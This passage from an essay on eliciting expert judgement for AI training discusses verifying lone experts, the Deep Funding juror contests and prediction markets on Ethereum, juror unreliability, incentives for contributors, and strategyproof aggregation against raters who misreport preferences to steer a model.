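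*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) assumes that more sophisticated raters know what less sophisticated ones believe. This is often true of physicians, who hear patients' theories every day. An expert could then report both the common view and what it misses, instead of having to choose between them. But if she is the only expert, nobody else can confirm what she says the common view misses. A confident crank could also describe the common view correctly and then disagree with it, and the other 19 reports would look the same in both cases. The developer needs a second expert or a gold item to tell the expert from the crank.

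A developer could remove much of the difficulty by comparing raters only with others in the same or a related field, as SciArena did. But the developer would have to check raters' credentials, which would make the scheme less open.

### Experts choose the judge

"Distilled human judgment" describes a contest in which experts privately judge a small sample of a collection and anyone may submit a model that judges all of it. The model that best matches the experts on the sample then judges the rest. Contestants can't tell which items the experts have judged, so they need to do well on all of them. The developer doesn't have to know who the contestants are or how their models work.

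Most of the experience comes from Ethereum, a blockchain that depends on hundreds of open-source software projects. Deep Funding, an experiment inspired by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, uses the method to divide money between them. Jurors see two projects and say which is more valuable to Ethereum and by how many times. The organisers look for a set of weights w, adding up to 1, that fits these answers as closely as possible:

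ln(w_A) − ln(w_B) ≈ ln(the juror's multiple)

This resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, except that jurors also report the size of the difference. Contestants try to predict the weights.

In a trial in late 2025, experts made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' report. The organisers received 30 models and used the winner's predictions to divide the funds. Traders also staked more than $10,000 in a prediction market on how the experts would judge. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers put up about $44,000 to keep the market running and got back about $38,000, so the market's predictions cost them about $6,000.

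An earlier contest tested whether models could predict where $1.5 million in grants would go. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best of 11 models had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. Models can evidently learn to predict how people will allocate money, but a low error doesn't show whether the allocation was good.

The next round, with $350,000 to distribute, relied more on the market. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that in a contest with fixed prizes, one person can enter many models and hope that one gets lucky. In a market, they have to back each prediction with money, and they can stick to the projects they know. For parts of the market, jurors check only a random selection, so traders have to prepare for all of it because they don't know what will be checked.

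Yeung and colleagues also deal with mistakes that jurors share. If a project's true value is w and jurors misjudge it by b on average, the market pays out at:

expected payout = w + b

A trader who knows about the bias makes money by copying it. Yeung and colleagues suggest keeping the jurors' identities secret, so that traders can't predict the bias and do best by estimating w. This might work for one juror's quirks, but traders would still know that lay raters in general tend to like long, confident answers. A contest to predict lay raters' judgements would therefore reward models that also score such answers highly.

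A contest also needs enough expert judgements to tell the models apart. Suppose 29 models are right 70% of the time, one is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With 100 expert judgements, the best score is likely to be around 80%, and the better model wins about one time in five. With 1,000 judgements, it wins about nine times in ten. Because luck contributes to any winning score, the developer should then measure the winner on fresh items.

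### What the Ethereum jurors did

The jurors' judgements were unreliable. Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for collecting them, analyses the trial in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated the differences between projects. Their median answer made one project worth five times as much as the other, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other data, that answer gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money, and the juror could not see this in the app.

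Niemerg's app showed jurors AI-written summaries of the projects, which they liked, and an AI's verdict on each pair. It also filled in weights for the smaller software components that each project depends on and asked the project's maintainers to correct them. Maintainers usually changed four to seven weights. One gave more weight to a component because of its role in future work that the AI had no information about, which is the kind of knowledge AI developers want from experts.

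But a suggestion can also influence the people checking it. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant named Anas reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few values, and so relied mainly on the app's pre-filled weights to predict their answers. If jurors leave most of the AI's numbers unchanged, contestants are partly rewarded for matching the AI. Developers could measure this influence by hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors.

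*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* describes another contestant, who replaced the jurors with nine language models. The models' 612 comparisons between the 45 projects predicted the jurors' choices quite well, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to get more use out of expert judgement. However, the jurors agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so predicting their choices may not be a strong test, and the models could share the jurors' mistakes.

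Simple statistics predicted the jurors' weights poorly. Anas also reports in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that the weight jurors gave a project had a correlation of only −0.13 with a standard measure of how heavily other projects depended on it. The jurors gave the most weight to the software that runs the network and to its specifications, which few other projects build on.

David Gasquez, whose project weights Niemerg used in designing the AI's suggestions, raises a more basic objection in his own notes, also called *Deep Funding*. He says there is no process for testing whether the final weights are good, and that the project needs claims that evidence could prove wrong. This is less of a problem for proofs, where experts can usually tell whether the winning model was right. In medicine, a contest could use confirmed diagnoses instead of experts' opinions, at least for the sample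 used to pick the winner.

Whatever the field, experts would still have to check what a language model writes after training against the winner.

### Does payment spoil the work?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Position: When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, argue that paying people in order to collect data quickly and at scale has neglected their own reasons for contributing. As a result, contributors lose interest, quality falls, and people are tempted to submit AI-written answers. Filtering out those answers would not address the cause. Santy and colleagues propose designing data collection around what already motivates people, so that they keep contributing without relying only on outside rewards.

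The example of the chatbot user supports part of this. Somebody who works only for the payment has a strong incentive to paste the questions into a chatbot, while a kidney specialist who wants a better tool would gain nothing by training it on a chatbot's opinions. Many of OpenAssistant's unpaid volunteers also enjoyed the work. But the paper is a position paper, and it doesn't establish how much payment harms the quality of expert judgements in particular.

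Deep Funding shows the risk of relying on goodwill. It paid the people who predicted the jurors' judgements, while the jurors received only recognition. Niemerg launched the app publicly in December 2025 and Buterin shared the announcement, but only about 50 people logged in and roughly 20 finished. Most of the data came from people the organisers had contacted personally, and the best came from sessions where an organiser sat down with a maintainer. Niemerg concludes that motivation was a bigger obstacle than the app's design.

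HLE offered prizes and put contributors' names on the paper, and nearly 1,000 people took part. The prizes didn't necessarily cause its errors, since the rule for choosing questions would have let mistakes through even if everyone had worked for free. When collecting expert judgements, it might be sensible to pay experts for their time, so that busy people can take part, and to recruit people who will use the resulting model.

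Niemerg suggests requiring someone from each project to judge before the project can receive any money. This would bring in people who know the software well, but they would also be judging their competitors.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Some contributors care more about the result than the payment. A drug company's employees might vote for answers that recommend its products. If they are careful and well informed, they can still pass every gold item about other drugs.

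*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof, meaning that raters can get a model closer to what they want by misreporting their preferences. Even one strategic rater can push the model far from what the group would want.

An example with averages shows why. Suppose five raters say how much better answer A is than answer B, and their honest scores are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1. The average is 1.4, so A wins. If the last rater reports −20 instead, the average becomes −2.4 and B wins. Asking raters only which answer is better doesn't prevent this, because a rater who chooses B every time can produce a very large gap in fitted scores.

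The median of the five scores is 2 in both cases. Buening and colleagues build on this with Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which estimates a separate reward for each rater, takes the median, and makes cautious choices where the data leave room for doubt. Raters can then gain little by lying, and the result gets closer to the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data grow. However, they also prove a trade-off between resisting manipulation and giving the group what it wants.

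A median has two further weaknesses in an open scheme. It only protects against manipulation by a minority of raters, so someone who opens enough accounts can still control it. It also ignores honest minorities. If four lay raters prefer a persuasive wrong diagnosis and a physician gives it −20 because it could kill the patient, the median ignores the physician's score just as it would a manipulator's.
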